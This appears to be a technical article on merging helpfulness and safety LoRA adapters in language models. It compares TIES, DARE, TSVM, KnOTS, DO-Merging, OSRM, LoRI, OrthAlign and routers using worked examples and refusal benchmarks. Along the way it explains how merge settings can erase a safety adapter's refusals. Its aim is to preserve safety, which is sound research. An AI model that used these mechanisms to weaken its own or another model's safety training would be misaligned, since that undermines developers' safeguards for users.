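Two updates can merge badly even when their cosine similarity is near zero, which developers often take as a sign that they will merge well. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (Stoica, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, a network with two weights, a and b, that turns an input x into b × max(0, ax). Both weights start at zero. One training run sets them to (1, 1), so the output is positive only when x is positive. Another sets them to (−1, 1), so the output is positive only when x is negative. The two updates have a cosine similarity of zero, but adding them gives (0, 2), and the network then outputs zero for every input.

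The two updates have a cosine similarity of zero, but the networks' outputs have opposite signs for every input except zero. If a positive output meant complying with a request, one network would comply with exactly the requests that the other refused. Averaging the two equally gives (0, 1), a network that outputs zero for every input. With unequal shares, the merged network's output has the same sign as that of the network with the larger share.

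Cosine similarity can also miss a strong conflict in one part of an update. Suppose two adapters have rank-8 updates, each with eight equally strong components. Seven components in each update are unrelated to those in the other, but the eighth components respond to the same input and push the output in opposite directions. The cosine similarity is only −0.125, even if that conflict determines whether the model refuses.

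Research on merging supports this concern. In *No Task Left Behind*, Marczak, Magistri and colleagues found that merging worked better when the merged update's components aligned well with those of the original updates. According to *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they also found that cosine similarity between updates is only weakly related to the benefit of merging, and that updates with low overall cosine similarity can overlap substantially in their strongest directions.

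In *Resolving Interference (RI)*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues define interference as how far the merged model's internal representations drift from those of the models that went into it. Measuring this drift requires running the models on some inputs, so the choice of inputs matters. For a safety adapter, a developer would want to include dangerous requests and harmless ones that look dangerous.

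### TIES: trim, elect and merge

TIES-Merging deals with small entries and opposite signs. As *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026) summarises it, the method has three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each update, keep the entries with the largest magnitudes and set the rest to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, choose the sign with the greater total magnitude across the updates.
3. **Merge.** Average only the nonzero entries that have the chosen sign.

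The table applies these steps to the example, keeping three of the four entries in each update.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Safety | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Helpfulness after trimming | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Safety after trimming | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | + | + |
| TIES result | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
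| Plain average | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

TIES helps safety on the third weight by trimming a small opposing entry, so the safety change keeps its full strength instead of shrinking to 0.075. On the first weight, however, the helpfulness entry is larger, so the safety change disappears. Over all four weights, the plain average is orthogonal to the safety update, while the TIES result has a cosine similarity of −0.32 with it, so here TIES moves the model away from what the safety adapter learned.

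The TIES sign vote can reflect a broad tendency among many models, but when only two adapters disagree on a sign, the larger entry determines it. If the entries of both updates follow independent normal distributions centred on zero, an adapter with twice the norm of the other determines the sign in about 70% of conflicts, and one with ten times the norm does so in about 94%. TIES relies on the assumption that larger changes matter more, but a safety adapter may need only small changes to make a model refuse.

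TIES trims each update separately, so the safety update keeps its largest entries even if they are much smaller than those of the helpfulness update. Trimming weakens it substantially only if safe behaviour depends on many small changes. *SimMerge* (2026) uses a simplified TIES rule for two models, with one threshold for both, which is riskier for a small safety update. With a threshold of 0.35, this rule would produce (0.8, 0.3, 0, 0) in the example, and the safety update would affect only the weight on which the adapters already agreed.

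A developer can enlarge the safety update before the vote, but the merged weight can then change abruptly. If the safety update is 2.6 times its original size, its first entry is −0.78 and loses to 0.8. At 2.7 times, the entry is −0.81 and wins, so the merged weight jumps from 0.8 to −0.81. Changing the merging coefficients after the vote doesn't help, because the vote has already removed the losing entries.

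When TIES merges LoRA adapters, its sign vote should use the weight updates rather than the low-rank factors, because reversing the signs of both factors leaves the update unchanged but can change the outcome of the vote. In the PEFT library, the `ties` option works on the factors, while `ties_svd` works on the updates.

TIES can also destroy a skill that plain addition preserves. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) merged fully fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter models for following instructions, solving maths problems and writing code. The maths model alone solved 64.2% of the school-level problems in the GSM8K benchmark. Merging it with the instruction model by task arithmetic, which adds the models' scaled updates, gave 66.3%, but TIES gave 15.8%. A TIES merge of the instruction and code models scored zero on both coding tests. Yet a TIES merge of all three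 models solved 62.6% of the maths problems, so results for one combination of models are weak evidence about another. Yu and colleagues suspect that trimming caused the losses. If TIES can remove most of a model's ability in maths, it could plausibly do the same to refusals.

### DARE and DELLA: dropping entries at random

DARE (drop and rescale) is the method that Yu and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It sets each entry of an update to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. If an entry starts at δ, its expected value afterwards is

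p × 0 + (1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ

For example, with p = 0.9, an entry of 0.2 becomes zero nine times out of ten and 2 the rest of the time, so its average is still 0.2. A layer multiplies each entry by an input and adds up the results, so its expected output also stays the same.

The expected value is an average over many random draws, but a developer uses only one. The standard deviation of an entry after DARE is |δ| × √(p/(1 − p)), which is three times the size of the original entry at p = 0.9. A layer sums thousands of entries, so much of this noise cancels, but the remaining noise grows with the size of the entries.

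Yu and colleagues found that their method, DARE, could usually remove 90% of an update's entries with little loss, and a 70-billion-parameter maths model still performed well after losing 99%. DARE worked when most entries were below about 0.002 in size. When they computed a code model's update from a more distant base model, many entries were above 0.01, and removing just 10% of all entries reduced the score on a coding test from 63.4% to zero. A developer should therefore check the size of an adapter's entries before using DARE on it.

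Yu and colleagues suggest that DARE reduces interference because fewer of the remaining entries overlap. At p = 0.9, both updates keep the entry at a given position only 1% of the time. But DARE also makes the remaining entries ten times as large, so the expected sum of the two updates is unchanged. If the updates push a layer's output in opposite directions, they still do so on average. When the instruction and maths models were merged, adding DARE to task arithmetic made almost no difference to maths performance, with 66.3% of problems solved either way.

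DARE helped more when Yu and colleagues used it before TIES. In the same merge, the maths score rose from 15.8% to 36.2%, and in the merge of the instruction and code models, the score on one coding test rose from zero to 18.3%. Random dropping gives small entries a chance to avoid the vote. On the first weight in the example, with p = 0.9, each update has a 9% chance of being the only one with an entry left. If the safety entry is the only one, it becomes −3 and faces no opposition. The expected result, provided that TIES trims only the zeros, is

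0.09 × 8 + 0.09 × (−3) + 0.01 × 8 = 0.53

This is close to the 0.5 from a plain sum, whereas TIES alone gives 0.8, so on average the combination mostly undoes the vote's bias towards the larger adapter. Any single draw could still remove an important safety entry. Stoica and colleagues made five random versions of each DARE merge and kept the one with the best validation score. A developer doing the same with a safety adapter would need dangerous requests in the validation set, because selecting for helpfulness alone could favour an unsafe draw.

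*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that DARE works only if its edit is random with respect to the product of each entry and the gradient of the loss. This product estimates how much the entry affects performance. The choice of entries itself doesn't have to be random. A merge of helpfulness and safety has two losses, so an edit that is harmless for one may still damage the other.

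DELLA is a variant of DARE that is more likely to drop entries of small magnitude (set them to zero) than entries of large magnitude. If entry i has drop probability pᵢ and survives, DELLA divides it by 1 − pᵢ, so its expected value doesn't change, by the same calculation as above. DELLA then elects signs as TIES does.

In the example, suppose the safety update's four entries have drop probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, in order, for an average of 0.75. Their total variance is then 0.46, compared with 0.59 if every entry had a drop probability of 0.75. The variance is lower because the largest entries, which contribute most of it, are kept more often. Small entries still keep their full value on average before the vote, so DELLA is gentler than trimming. But the larger adapter still has an advantage when two kept entries have opposite signs.

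In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out that deleting single entries also breaks the links between rows and columns that give a LoRA update its low-rank structure. After TIES or DARE, the merged update usually no longer fits into a small pair of factors. The developer has to either add it to the base model's weights or approximate it at low rank with SVD, and the approximation brings back some of the noise or some of the deleted entries.

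### TSVM: separating overlapping directions

Task singular vector merging (TSVM), the method of Gargiulo and colleagues, works on whole components. For T updates to one layer, it proceeds as follows:

1. Use SVD to split each update into components, and keep the strongest 1/T of them.
2. Put the output directions of all the updates side by side in a matrix U and the input directions in a matrix V.
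3. Replace the columns of U with the closest set of orthogonal directions, and do the same for V. If the SVD of U is PDQᵀ, the new matrix is PQᵀ.
4. Multiply the new directions and the original strengths together, scale the result and add it to the base model.

The first step has little effect on LoRA adapters. A fully fine-tuned 4096 by 4096 matrix can have 4,096 components, and keeping half removes 2,048 of them. A rank-8 adapter has at most eight nonzero components, so the step keeps all of them unless the developer calculates half from those eight instead of from 4,096.

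With two directions, the third step turns both by the same amount until they are at right angles. If they start 60 degrees apart, each turns by only 15 degrees, but if they start 10 degrees apart, each turns by 40 degrees, which alters both adapters considerably.

The second case is a concern for safety because both adapters need to respond to a dangerous request, one by answering it and the other by refusing, so their input directions may well be close together. If the directions start 10 degrees apart, TSVM reduces the safety adapter's response to its original input direction to 77% of its former strength. The helpfulness adapter's response to that same direction falls from 98% to 64% of full strength. TSVM therefore reduces interference but also weakens the response that the safety adapter learned. It treats shared directions as accidental, but helpfulness and safety adapters are likely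 to share them because both need to respond to the same requests.

TSVM doesn't correct for differences in size either. It leaves the strengths of the remaining components unchanged, and Gargiulo and colleagues warn that updates with larger strengths can bias the merge in their favour.

Merging eight fully fine-tuned ViT-B/32 image-classification models with TSVM gave an average accuracy of 85.9%, compared with 70.8% for task arithmetic. But when Zheng and colleagues merged LoRA adapters for the same eight tasks, TSVM raised accuracy only from 74.1% to 76.2%. The two tests had different training set-ups, and Zheng and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Even so, developers can't assume that TSVM's results on full fine-tuning will carry over to adapters.

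### KnOTS: a shared basis for LoRA updates

Stoica and colleagues developed KnOTS because methods such as TIES worked less well on LoRA adapters than on fully fine-tuned models. They fed the same inputs to pairs of updates and measured how similar the outputs were using centered kernel alignment. The outputs were very similar for updates from full fine-tuning but much less similar for LoRA updates. They argue that this is because each adapter can use only a few directions, which are fitted to its own data.

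KnOTS places the updates side by side in one wide matrix and applies SVD to it:

[ΔW₁, ΔW₂] = UΣ[V₁ᵀ, V₂ᵀ]

Each update now equals UΣVᵢᵀ. Both updates share the output directions U and strengths Σ, and differ only in Vᵢ. A developer merges V₁ and V₂ with an existing method, then multiplies the result by UΣ. With TIES, the trimming step uses ΣVᵢᵀ because Vᵢ alone doesn't include the strength of each direction.

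KnOTS does not change a plain weighted sum, because UΣ(λ₁V₁ᵀ + λ₂V₂ᵀ) equals λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂. It makes a difference only with methods that trim or vote, such as TIES. TIES normally compares the adapters one weight at a time, but after KnOTS it compares how they affect the same output direction, which is closer to comparing what they do.

The next table gives the accuracy of merged LoRA adapters as a percentage of the accuracy of the individual ones.

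| Model and tasks | Task arithmetic | TIES | KnOTS with TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, eight image tasks | 63.7 | 63.7 | 68.0 |
| ViT-L/14, eight image tasks | 74.4 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, six language tasks | 90.2 | 90.0 | 92.9 |

All the language tasks involved judging whether one sentence follows from another. KnOTS improved DARE combined with TIES much less, from 63.7% to 63.9% on ViT-B/32 and from 90.9% to 91.1% on Llama. KnOTS's lead over TIES stayed above four percentage points as Stoica and colleagues merged more of the image adapters, but they report this only for merges of more than two. KnOTS may therefore help less when merging only two adapters, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

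*PGSB* (2026) criticises KnOTS for not giving the updates a shared basis for both inputs and outputs, and for running SVD on full-size matrices, which loses some of LoRA's efficiency. The extra computation matters little with only two adapters, since a developer merges them once. The sign vote is a bigger problem because a larger helpfulness update can still outvote the safety update in the shared basis. The larger update also has more influence on which directions the SVD ranks as strongest.

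### DO-Merging: separating size from direction

Zheng and colleagues designed DO-Merging, short for "decouple and orthogonalize", to stop large adapters from dominating small ones. It first makes small changes to the factors by gradient descent. The objective penalises overlap between adapters as well as the size of the changes, and it requires no training data. The method then multiplies each pair of factors to get the updates and splits every column into a length and a direction. It merges the lengths and directions separately:

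merged update = λ × (sum of lengths) × (sum of directions)

Suppose a helpfulness column is (8, 0) and a safety column is (0, 2). Their plain average is (4, 1), which points mostly towards helpfulness. DO-Merging adds the lengths to get 10 and the directions to get (1, 1), then multiplies the two sums and scales the product by λ. Setting λ = ¼ averages the lengths and the directions, giving (2.5, 2.5), so the two adapters have equal influence.

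This protects a small safety update, but it assumes that a column's length is unrelated to its importance. If the safety column were (0, 0.01), perhaps because the adapter had learned nothing useful there, the merged column would be about (2, 2), and DO-Merging would have made the safety change 200 times as large. Equal influence also gives the developer less control, because scaling up the safety update before the merge changes the shared length but not the direction.

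Both parts of the method improved accuracy in tests on image tasks. On ViT-B/32, accuracy was 74.1% with neither part, 74.9% after separating size from direction, 76.9% after reducing overlap and 77.9% with both. Accuracy dropped sharply when Zheng and colleagues deliberately increased the overlap. This is good evidence that overlap in the weights harms merges of unrelated tasks, but it doesn't show that removing the overlap would resolve a conflict between helpfulness and safety training over whether to answer a dangerous request.

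### How the methods compare on language models

Zheng and colleagues also compared most of these methods on LoRA adapters for language models. The Llama-3-8B column shows average accuracy on six sentence-comparison tasks. The Qwen-14B columns show results for a merge of three adapters, one each for MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) and BBQ (social bias). All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

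| Method | Llama-3-8B | MMLU | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.8 | 69.3 | 51.3 | 80.7 |
| Individual adapters | 92.5 | 68.4 | 54.3 | 93.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 83.6 | 67.6 | 53.4 | 78.2 |
| TIES | 83.6 | 68.3 | 50.0 | 84.1 |
| KnOTS | 84.7 | 68.2 | 52.5 | 83.6 |
| TSVM | 85.8 | 68.1 | 52.2 | 82.4 |
| DO-Merging | 87.1 | 68.5 | 53.9 | 85.0 |

DO-Merging did best in every column, though its developers ran the comparison. TIES did no better than task arithmetic on Llama. On Qwen, it was well ahead on bias but fell below the base model on TruthfulQA.

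None of these tasks tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests or wrongly refuses safe ones. On BBQ, the closest to a safety objective, the individual adapter raised the score by 12.8 points, but the best merge kept only a third of that gain, and task arithmetic left the model more biased than before. Yang and colleagues did test several of these methods on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and a later section covers their comparison with joint training.

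The tasks also conflict in a different way from helpfulness and safety. Reading a house number and recognizing a traffic sign take different skills, but a merged model can in principle do both. Stoica and colleagues made their image test harder by pooling all eight datasets and their 748 labels without telling the model which task each image came from, and KnOTS raised the accuracy of TIES from 43.6% to 46.8%. But each image still had one correct label, whereas a helpfulness adapter and a safety adapter can learn to prefer opposite answers to the same question.

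## Training adapters so that they can be merged

Methods that edit finished adapters can address conflicts only after training has produced them. A developer who controls the training can limit some of those conflicts by matching the adapters' set-ups and restricting the directions in which each adapter can change the model.

### What has to match

Adapters, like the models in a soup, must start from the same base checkpoint (the same saved version of the model), because each update corrects one particular set of weights. Most other mismatches between adapters are easier to fix.

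| What differs | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The matrices have different shapes or roles | None |
| Base checkpoint, from separate pretraining runs | The updates correct unrelated weights | None, even if the shapes match |
| Base checkpoint, one fine-tuned from the other | The updates correct different starting weights | Retrain one adapter, or merge the complete models |
| Adapted layers | One adapter has no update in some layers | Treat the missing updates as zero |
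| Rank | The factors have different shapes | Concatenate the factors or merge the updates |
| Scaling α/r | One adapter may be too strong or too weak | Multiply each B by its own α/r before merging |

A checkpoint mismatch is easy to miss because a program will add any two matrices of the same shape without reporting an error. Scaling errors are just as easy to miss. For example, an adapter with rank 16 and α = 16 has a scaling of 1, and one with rank 32 and α = 64 has a scaling of 2. A program that used only the stored factors would add the rank-32 adapter at half its trained strength.

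Adapters with matching set-ups can still merge badly. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) merged each of 81 LoRA adapters for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with random selections of the others. Each adapter was almost perfect on its own task before merging. Adapters kept more of their accuracy if the base model had already been fairly good at the task. The adapters that merged worst had unusually large updates, but update size otherwise predicted little. The study didn't test refusals, but it suggests that a safety adapter is more likely to merge badly if it has to teach refusal from scratch than if it strengthens a tendency the base model already has.

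### OSRM: an A that other inputs barely activate

Suppose h is the input to a layer when the model handles an ordinary helpfulness prompt. After a merge, the layer's output is

(W₀ + B₁A₁)h + B₂A₂h

where adapter 1 is for helpfulness and adapter 2 for safety. The last term is the safety adapter's disturbance of a prompt that has nothing to do with safety. It disappears if A₂h = 0, whatever B₂ contains. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, built OSRM (Orthogonal Subspaces for Robust model Merging) on this observation. If the rows of H are layer inputs from the other task, OSRM chooses A₂ to

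minimise ‖A₂Hᵀ‖² subject to A₂A₂ᵀ = I

The condition makes the rows of A₂ orthogonal and of length 1, which rules out the useless solution A₂ = 0. For each layer, the method works as follows:

1. Run about 100 examples of the other task through the model and record the layer's inputs.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of those inputs and its eigenvectors, which are the independent directions in which the inputs vary.
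3. Take the r directions with the least variation as the rows of A₂.
4. Set B₂ to zero, train both factors as usual and merge with any method.

Freezing A₂ after step 3 would preserve the constraint exactly, but Zhang and Zhou found that it can badly reduce an adapter's accuracy on its own task. They use the solution only as a starting point for training, which changed A by at most about 14%.

On Llama-3-8B, with adapters for eight language-understanding tasks, OSRM raised the average score of a task-arithmetic merge from 63.3 to 72.8. More than half of that gain came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score rose from 10.0 to 52.9. Scores fell on three tasks. With TIES, OSRM made almost no difference (53.0 without it, 52.7 with it), and on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 it raised the task-arithmetic average by only 1.1 points. Zhang and Zhou report no safety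 scores. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a safety score for OSRM, but its figures come from a simulator and pilot runs.

OSRM may help little when merging only two adapters. In Zhang and Zhou's tests on a smaller model, it showed an advantage only when they merged more than five tasks. This may be because they average each task's examples into a single vector per layer to save memory. With only one other task, H then has a single row, so the constraint rules out only one of the 4,096 input directions in a typical Llama-3-8B layer.

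OSRM also assumes that the two tasks have different inputs, but helpfulness and safety adapters can train on the same prompts, as with PKU-SafeRLHF. OSRM would then start the safety adapter in the directions where its own training prompts vary least, which would make it less responsive to the requests it has to recognise. A developer could collect H from harmless prompts only, but the result would depend on how well those prompts cover real use. *DyME* (2025), which applies similar constraints to image models, warns that orthogonality on training prompts doesn't guarantee orthogonality on other prompts.

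### LoRI: frozen random A matrices

Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, avoid the need for the other task's data by relying on chance. Each adapter gets its own random A, which never changes, and training adjusts only B:

ΔW = (B ⊙ M)A

M is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so entries of B can be nonzero only where M is one. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space usually have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016. So A₁A₂ᵀ is close to zero relative to the size of the factors, even though neither developer knows anything about the other's adapter.

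The sparse version gets its mask from a trial run. It first trains B without restrictions and records the positions of the largest 10% of entries across the whole model. It then resets B to zero and trains again, updating only the entries at those positions. The dense version uses no mask.

Unlike most merging studies, LoRI includes a safety adapter. Zhang and colleagues trained the adapter on general instructions plus 2,000 safety examples, and merged it with adapters for language understanding, maths and code. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark that each model refused. All the merges use concatenation.

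| Adapter type | Llama-3-8B, safety adapter alone | Llama-3-8B, merged | Mistral-7B, safety adapter alone | Mistral-7B, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.6 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 75.6 |
| LoRI, dense B | 92.8 | 86.6 | 94.7 | 83.8 |
| LoRI, sparse B | 93.8 | 84.7 | 95.9 | 79.4 |

After merging, dense LoRI kept more refusals than ordinary LoRA on both models, but the loss was still serious. The share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 7.2% before merging to 13.4% after on Llama, and from 5.3% to 16.2% on Mistral. Ordinary LoRA adapters merged with DARE did almost as well on Mistral, failing to refuse 16.6%. The study doesn't report over-refusal.

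The effect on other skills was mixed. On Llama, the merged model's success rate at writing working code in one attempt rose from 13.0% with ordinary LoRA to 40.5% with dense LoRI, while language understanding fell from 85.0% to 83.2% and maths from 57.8% to 55.8%. Sparse LoRI did worse than dense LoRI on all of these measures, so the improvement in merging doesn't seem to come from the mask. But the sparse adapters were merged with smaller coefficients, 0.3 instead of 0.4, which may explain part of the gap.

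Orthogonality may not be the main reason for LoRI's advantage either, because ordinary adapters also start from independent random A matrices. Pulici and colleagues compared 11,175 pairs of ordinary adapters and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.0066 between their updates. Two adapters that started from independent A matrices would have a similarity of only about 0.0018 even if they received identical gradients. The measured figure is higher because training moved the A matrices towards input directions the adapters shared. Freezing A prevents that drift but also leaves fewer weights to train, and either change could have helped.

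Zhang and colleagues consider merging insufficient for applications that need strong safety guarantees. They suggest training an adapter on safety first and then training the same adapter on the new task. In that setting the mask did help, and sparse LoRI preserved refusals best.

### Orthogonal inputs with opposite outputs

Random matrices make A₁A₂ᵀ small, and a penalty during training can make it smaller. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) uses a penalty from an earlier method, O-LoRA, which adds γ‖A₁A₂ᵀ‖² to the loss of the adapter in training, where γ sets the strength. But even an exact zero has a limited effect. Take two rank-1 adapters:

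A₁ = (1, 0), B₁ = (1, 0)ᵀ for helpfulness

A₂ = (0, 1), B₂ = (−1, 0)ᵀ for safety

Here A₁A₂ᵀ = 0, and the cosine similarity of the two updates is also zero. The helpfulness adapter responds only to the first input and the safety adapter only to the second, but both change the first output.

| Input | Helpfulness adapter adds | Safety adapter adds | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
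| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |

Suppose the first input is high when a user wants detailed instructions, and the second is high when the topic is dangerous. A request for detailed instructions on a dangerous topic activates both, so the changes cancel and the layer behaves as if it had no adapters. The constraint on A separates the features that each adapter responds to, but one prompt can contain both features. To keep the outputs from overlapping, a developer needs a constraint on B, B₁ᵀB₂ = 0.

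### OrthAlign: separate output directions

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, restrict the outputs. Their method trains the objectives in sequence, so it isn't a way to merge adapters from independent runs. With safety first, the steps are:

1. Train a safety adapter with DPO.
2. Use SVD to split its update into components, and protect the output directions of the strongest ones.
3. Choose k of the remaining output directions for helpfulness. To set k, give those directions the average strength of the protected ones, and measure how far the reward on safety data falls. A search finds the largest k that keeps the reward above a chosen level, by default at least two-thirds of the original.
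4. Train on helpfulness, and project every gradient onto the k chosen directions.

If the columns of U are the protected directions and those of Û the chosen ones, the projection is P = ÛÛᵀ and the constraint on the new update is

UᵀΔW = 0

The paper's theory places the constraint on A, but the method multiplies the gradient by P from the left, which restricts output directions. Training the helpfulness adapter requires the finished safety update, some safety data and a way to score the model on that data. The two adapters don't need to cover the same layers. Lin and colleagues adapted all layer types for safety but only the attention layers for helpfulness.

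They tested models based on Llama 3, with safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF and helpfulness data from either HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback. "Harmless" is the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a safety classifier accepted, and "helpful" is a win rate on general questions.

| Method | Harmless, HelpSteer2 | Helpful, HelpSteer2 | Harmless, UltraFeedback | Helpful, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
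| DPO without the projection | 71.2 | 59.2 | 66.5 | 72.3 |
| Soup of separate adapters | 60.4 | 67.3 | 56.3 | 63.3 |
| KnOTS merge | 83.2 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 59.7 |
| OrthAlign | 93.8 | 65.7 | 88.1 | 69.9 |

The comparison with DPO is the best test of the constraint. The projection raised the harmless rate by more than 20 points on both datasets and lowered helpfulness by only 2.4 points on UltraFeedback. An adapter trained only for safety scored 90.4 for harmlessness and 35.9 for helpfulness, so OrthAlign kept most of that adapter's safety and was much more helpful. Its lead over the soup and KnOTS is weaker evidence of the constraint's effect, because those methods combined separately trained adapters. As with LoRI, the benchmarks don't measure refusals of harmless requests.

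When Lin and colleagues manually set k, the size of the space left for helpfulness, the harmless rate fell from 93.8% at k = 12 to 81.3% at k = 26, while helpfulness hardly changed above k = 14. Training on helpfulness first and safety second gave scores of 92.7 for harmlessness and 61.9 for helpfulness, making the model safer but less helpful than one trained in the reverse order.

OrthAlign assumes that the strongest directions of the safety update are the ones that safety depends on. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give reason to doubt this. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the main directions in which safety or general alignment training had changed the weights. When they kept only those directions of a later update, useful training was more useful and harmful training more harmful than when they kept random directions.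 They then trained models on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful examples and removed the same directions from the update, which reduced both harmfulness and maths ability. Any change in these directions seems to have a large effect, so reserving them for safety may deprive the helpfulness adapter of its most effective directions. OrthAlign still scores well, so the remaining directions can be enough, at least for these two objectives.

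### Why later layers can still mix the effects

Even adapters with orthogonal inputs and orthogonal outputs can interfere in later layers. If the safety adapter in the small example had B₂ = (0, 1)ᵀ instead, each adapter would have its own output, but a unit in the next layer could still combine the two outputs, u and v, by computing max(0, u − v).

- With the helpfulness adapter alone, the input (1, 1) gives u = 1 and v = 0, and the unit outputs 1.
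- With the safety adapter alone, u = 0 and v = 1, and the unit outputs 0, just as it does with no adapter.
- With both, u = 1 and v = 1, and the unit again outputs 0.

The safety adapter has no effect on this unit by itself, yet it cancels the whole effect of the helpfulness adapter. The next layer subtracts one output from the other and cuts off the result at zero, so the joint effect is not the sum of the separate ones. Attention layers create a similar problem because they multiply queries by keys. If one adapter changes the queries and the other changes the keys, the product includes a term that neither adapter produces alone.

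An experiment with image models suggests that the problem occurs in practice. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, merged pairs of adapters for 30 visual concepts, using random masks so that no two adapters changed the same output of a layer. As a control, they used equally strong masks that could overlap. When participants chose the image that better represented both concepts, they preferred the strictly orthogonal version to the control only 52.7% of the time, so perfect orthogonality within each layer had done almost nothing to keep the concepts apart. They preferred a plain sum with no masks to the orthogonal version 81.3% of the time, probably because the masks reduced image quality.

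### What the constraints cost

The three designs differ most in how much the training runs have to share.

| Design | Needed from the other objective | Can both adapters train at once? | Adding a third objective later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRM | Layer inputs from about 100 examples | Yes, after an exchange of inputs | The new adapter can avoid the old inputs, but the old adapters can't avoid the new ones |
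| LoRI | Nothing | Yes | Draw another random A |
| OrthAlign | The finished update, and data to check that objective | No | Train it last, in the directions that remain |

OSRM can't be applied after training to avoid this coordination. When Zhang and Zhou tried to fit already trained updates to the constrained A matrices, the adapters' average score on their own tasks fell from 88.1 to 35.1.

Restricting an adapter doesn't necessarily make it worse at its own task. LoRI's single adapters performed about as well as ordinary ones even though their random A matrices were frozen, whereas freezing A hurt OSRM's performance. This is likely because a random A still captures some of the variation in the adapter's own inputs. OSRM chooses directions in which the other task's inputs barely vary, and in a shared base model those directions may carry little information about any task.

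A layer with 4,096 inputs has space for 128 rank-32 adapters with fully orthogonal A matrices, which in practice leaves ample room for more objectives. When Lin and colleagues added truthfulness as a third objective, OrthAlign's harmless rate fell only from 93.8% to 91.3% with HelpSteer2 and from 88.1% to 87.3% with UltraFeedback.

With OrthAlign, replacing an objective is harder than adding one. If a developer finds a flaw in the safety adapter and retrains it, the adapter's output directions change, and the helpfulness adapter may no longer be orthogonal to it. The helpfulness adapter was also trained with the safety adapter already in place, so lowering the safety adapter's share would put the helpfulness adapter in a model it wasn't trained in. With LoRI, as with ordinary adapters, a developer can replace either adapter or change its share without retraining the other, but the merged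 model loses more of its refusals.

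## Choosing the mix for each input: routers over LoRA experts

A merged model applies the safety adapter at the same strength to every request. Developers can avoid this by leaving the adapters unmerged and adding a router, which sets how much each adapter contributes while the model runs. Researchers call this design a mixture of experts, where each adapter is an expert. Ideally, the router would use the safety adapter for dangerous requests and the helpfulness adapter for the rest.

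### When routing differs from merging

At a single weight matrix, merging the updates gives the same result as adding up the adapters' outputs. For an input x, leaving out the scaling α/r,

(W₀ + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂)x = W₀x + λ₁B₁A₁x + λ₂B₂A₂x

Merging the two updates with coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ and applying the result to x gives the same output as applying each adapter separately and adding the outputs with those coefficients. If the coefficients never change, keeping the adapters separate therefore gives the same model with more computation. A router helps only if λ₁ and λ₂ vary with the input, the token or the layer.

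A developer doesn't need a router at run time if the mix varies only between layers. If the safety adapter always has a share of 0.8 in layer 10 and 0.3 in layer 20, the developer can merge the adapters in each layer using that layer's coefficients. The adapters have to stay separate only when the shares depend on the text.

The equality holds for one matrix but not for a whole feed-forward block, which has a nonlinear step between its matrices. For example, a block might compute b × max(0, ax), with a = b = 1 in the base model. One adapter raises both weights to 3, and the other leaves them unchanged. For an input of 1, the two versions output 9 and 1, which average to 5. Averaging the weights instead gives a = b = 2 and an output of 4. A system that blends the outputs of whole blocks therefore differs from a soup even when its coefficients are constant.

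### How much a better mix could gain

Kong and colleagues estimated how much choosing λ for each prompt could help. They tried many coefficients on every prompt, kept the ones with the highest weighted reward, and compared the result with setting λ = μ for every prompt. On their Beaver task, which sets helpfulness against safety, the average score at equal preference weights rose 12%, from 0.582 to 0.655.

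The largest gap was on news summaries, where the score rose from 0.600 to 0.749. Setting λ = μ therefore lost 19.8% of the attainable score. Kong and colleagues report this loss as up to 24.7% of attainable utility, but that figure is the difference divided by the lower score.

A real router would gain less, because this search chose the coefficients after seeing the scores and could exploit quirks of the reward models. Part of the gain might also come from a better fixed λ, which wouldn't require choosing a mix for each prompt. But the trade-off between objectives doesn't explain all of the gain, because choosing a mix for each prompt scored 6.4% higher than using the helpfulness adapter alone even when only helpfulness counted.

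### MidPO: one gate for each adapter

In MidPO, Qi and colleagues trained a safety adapter and a helpfulness adapter for Alpaca-7B, froze both, and then trained a router to balance them. The adapters have rank 16 and change only the last matrix of each feed-forward block, so if the router's coefficients were constant, the system would be an ordinary merge.

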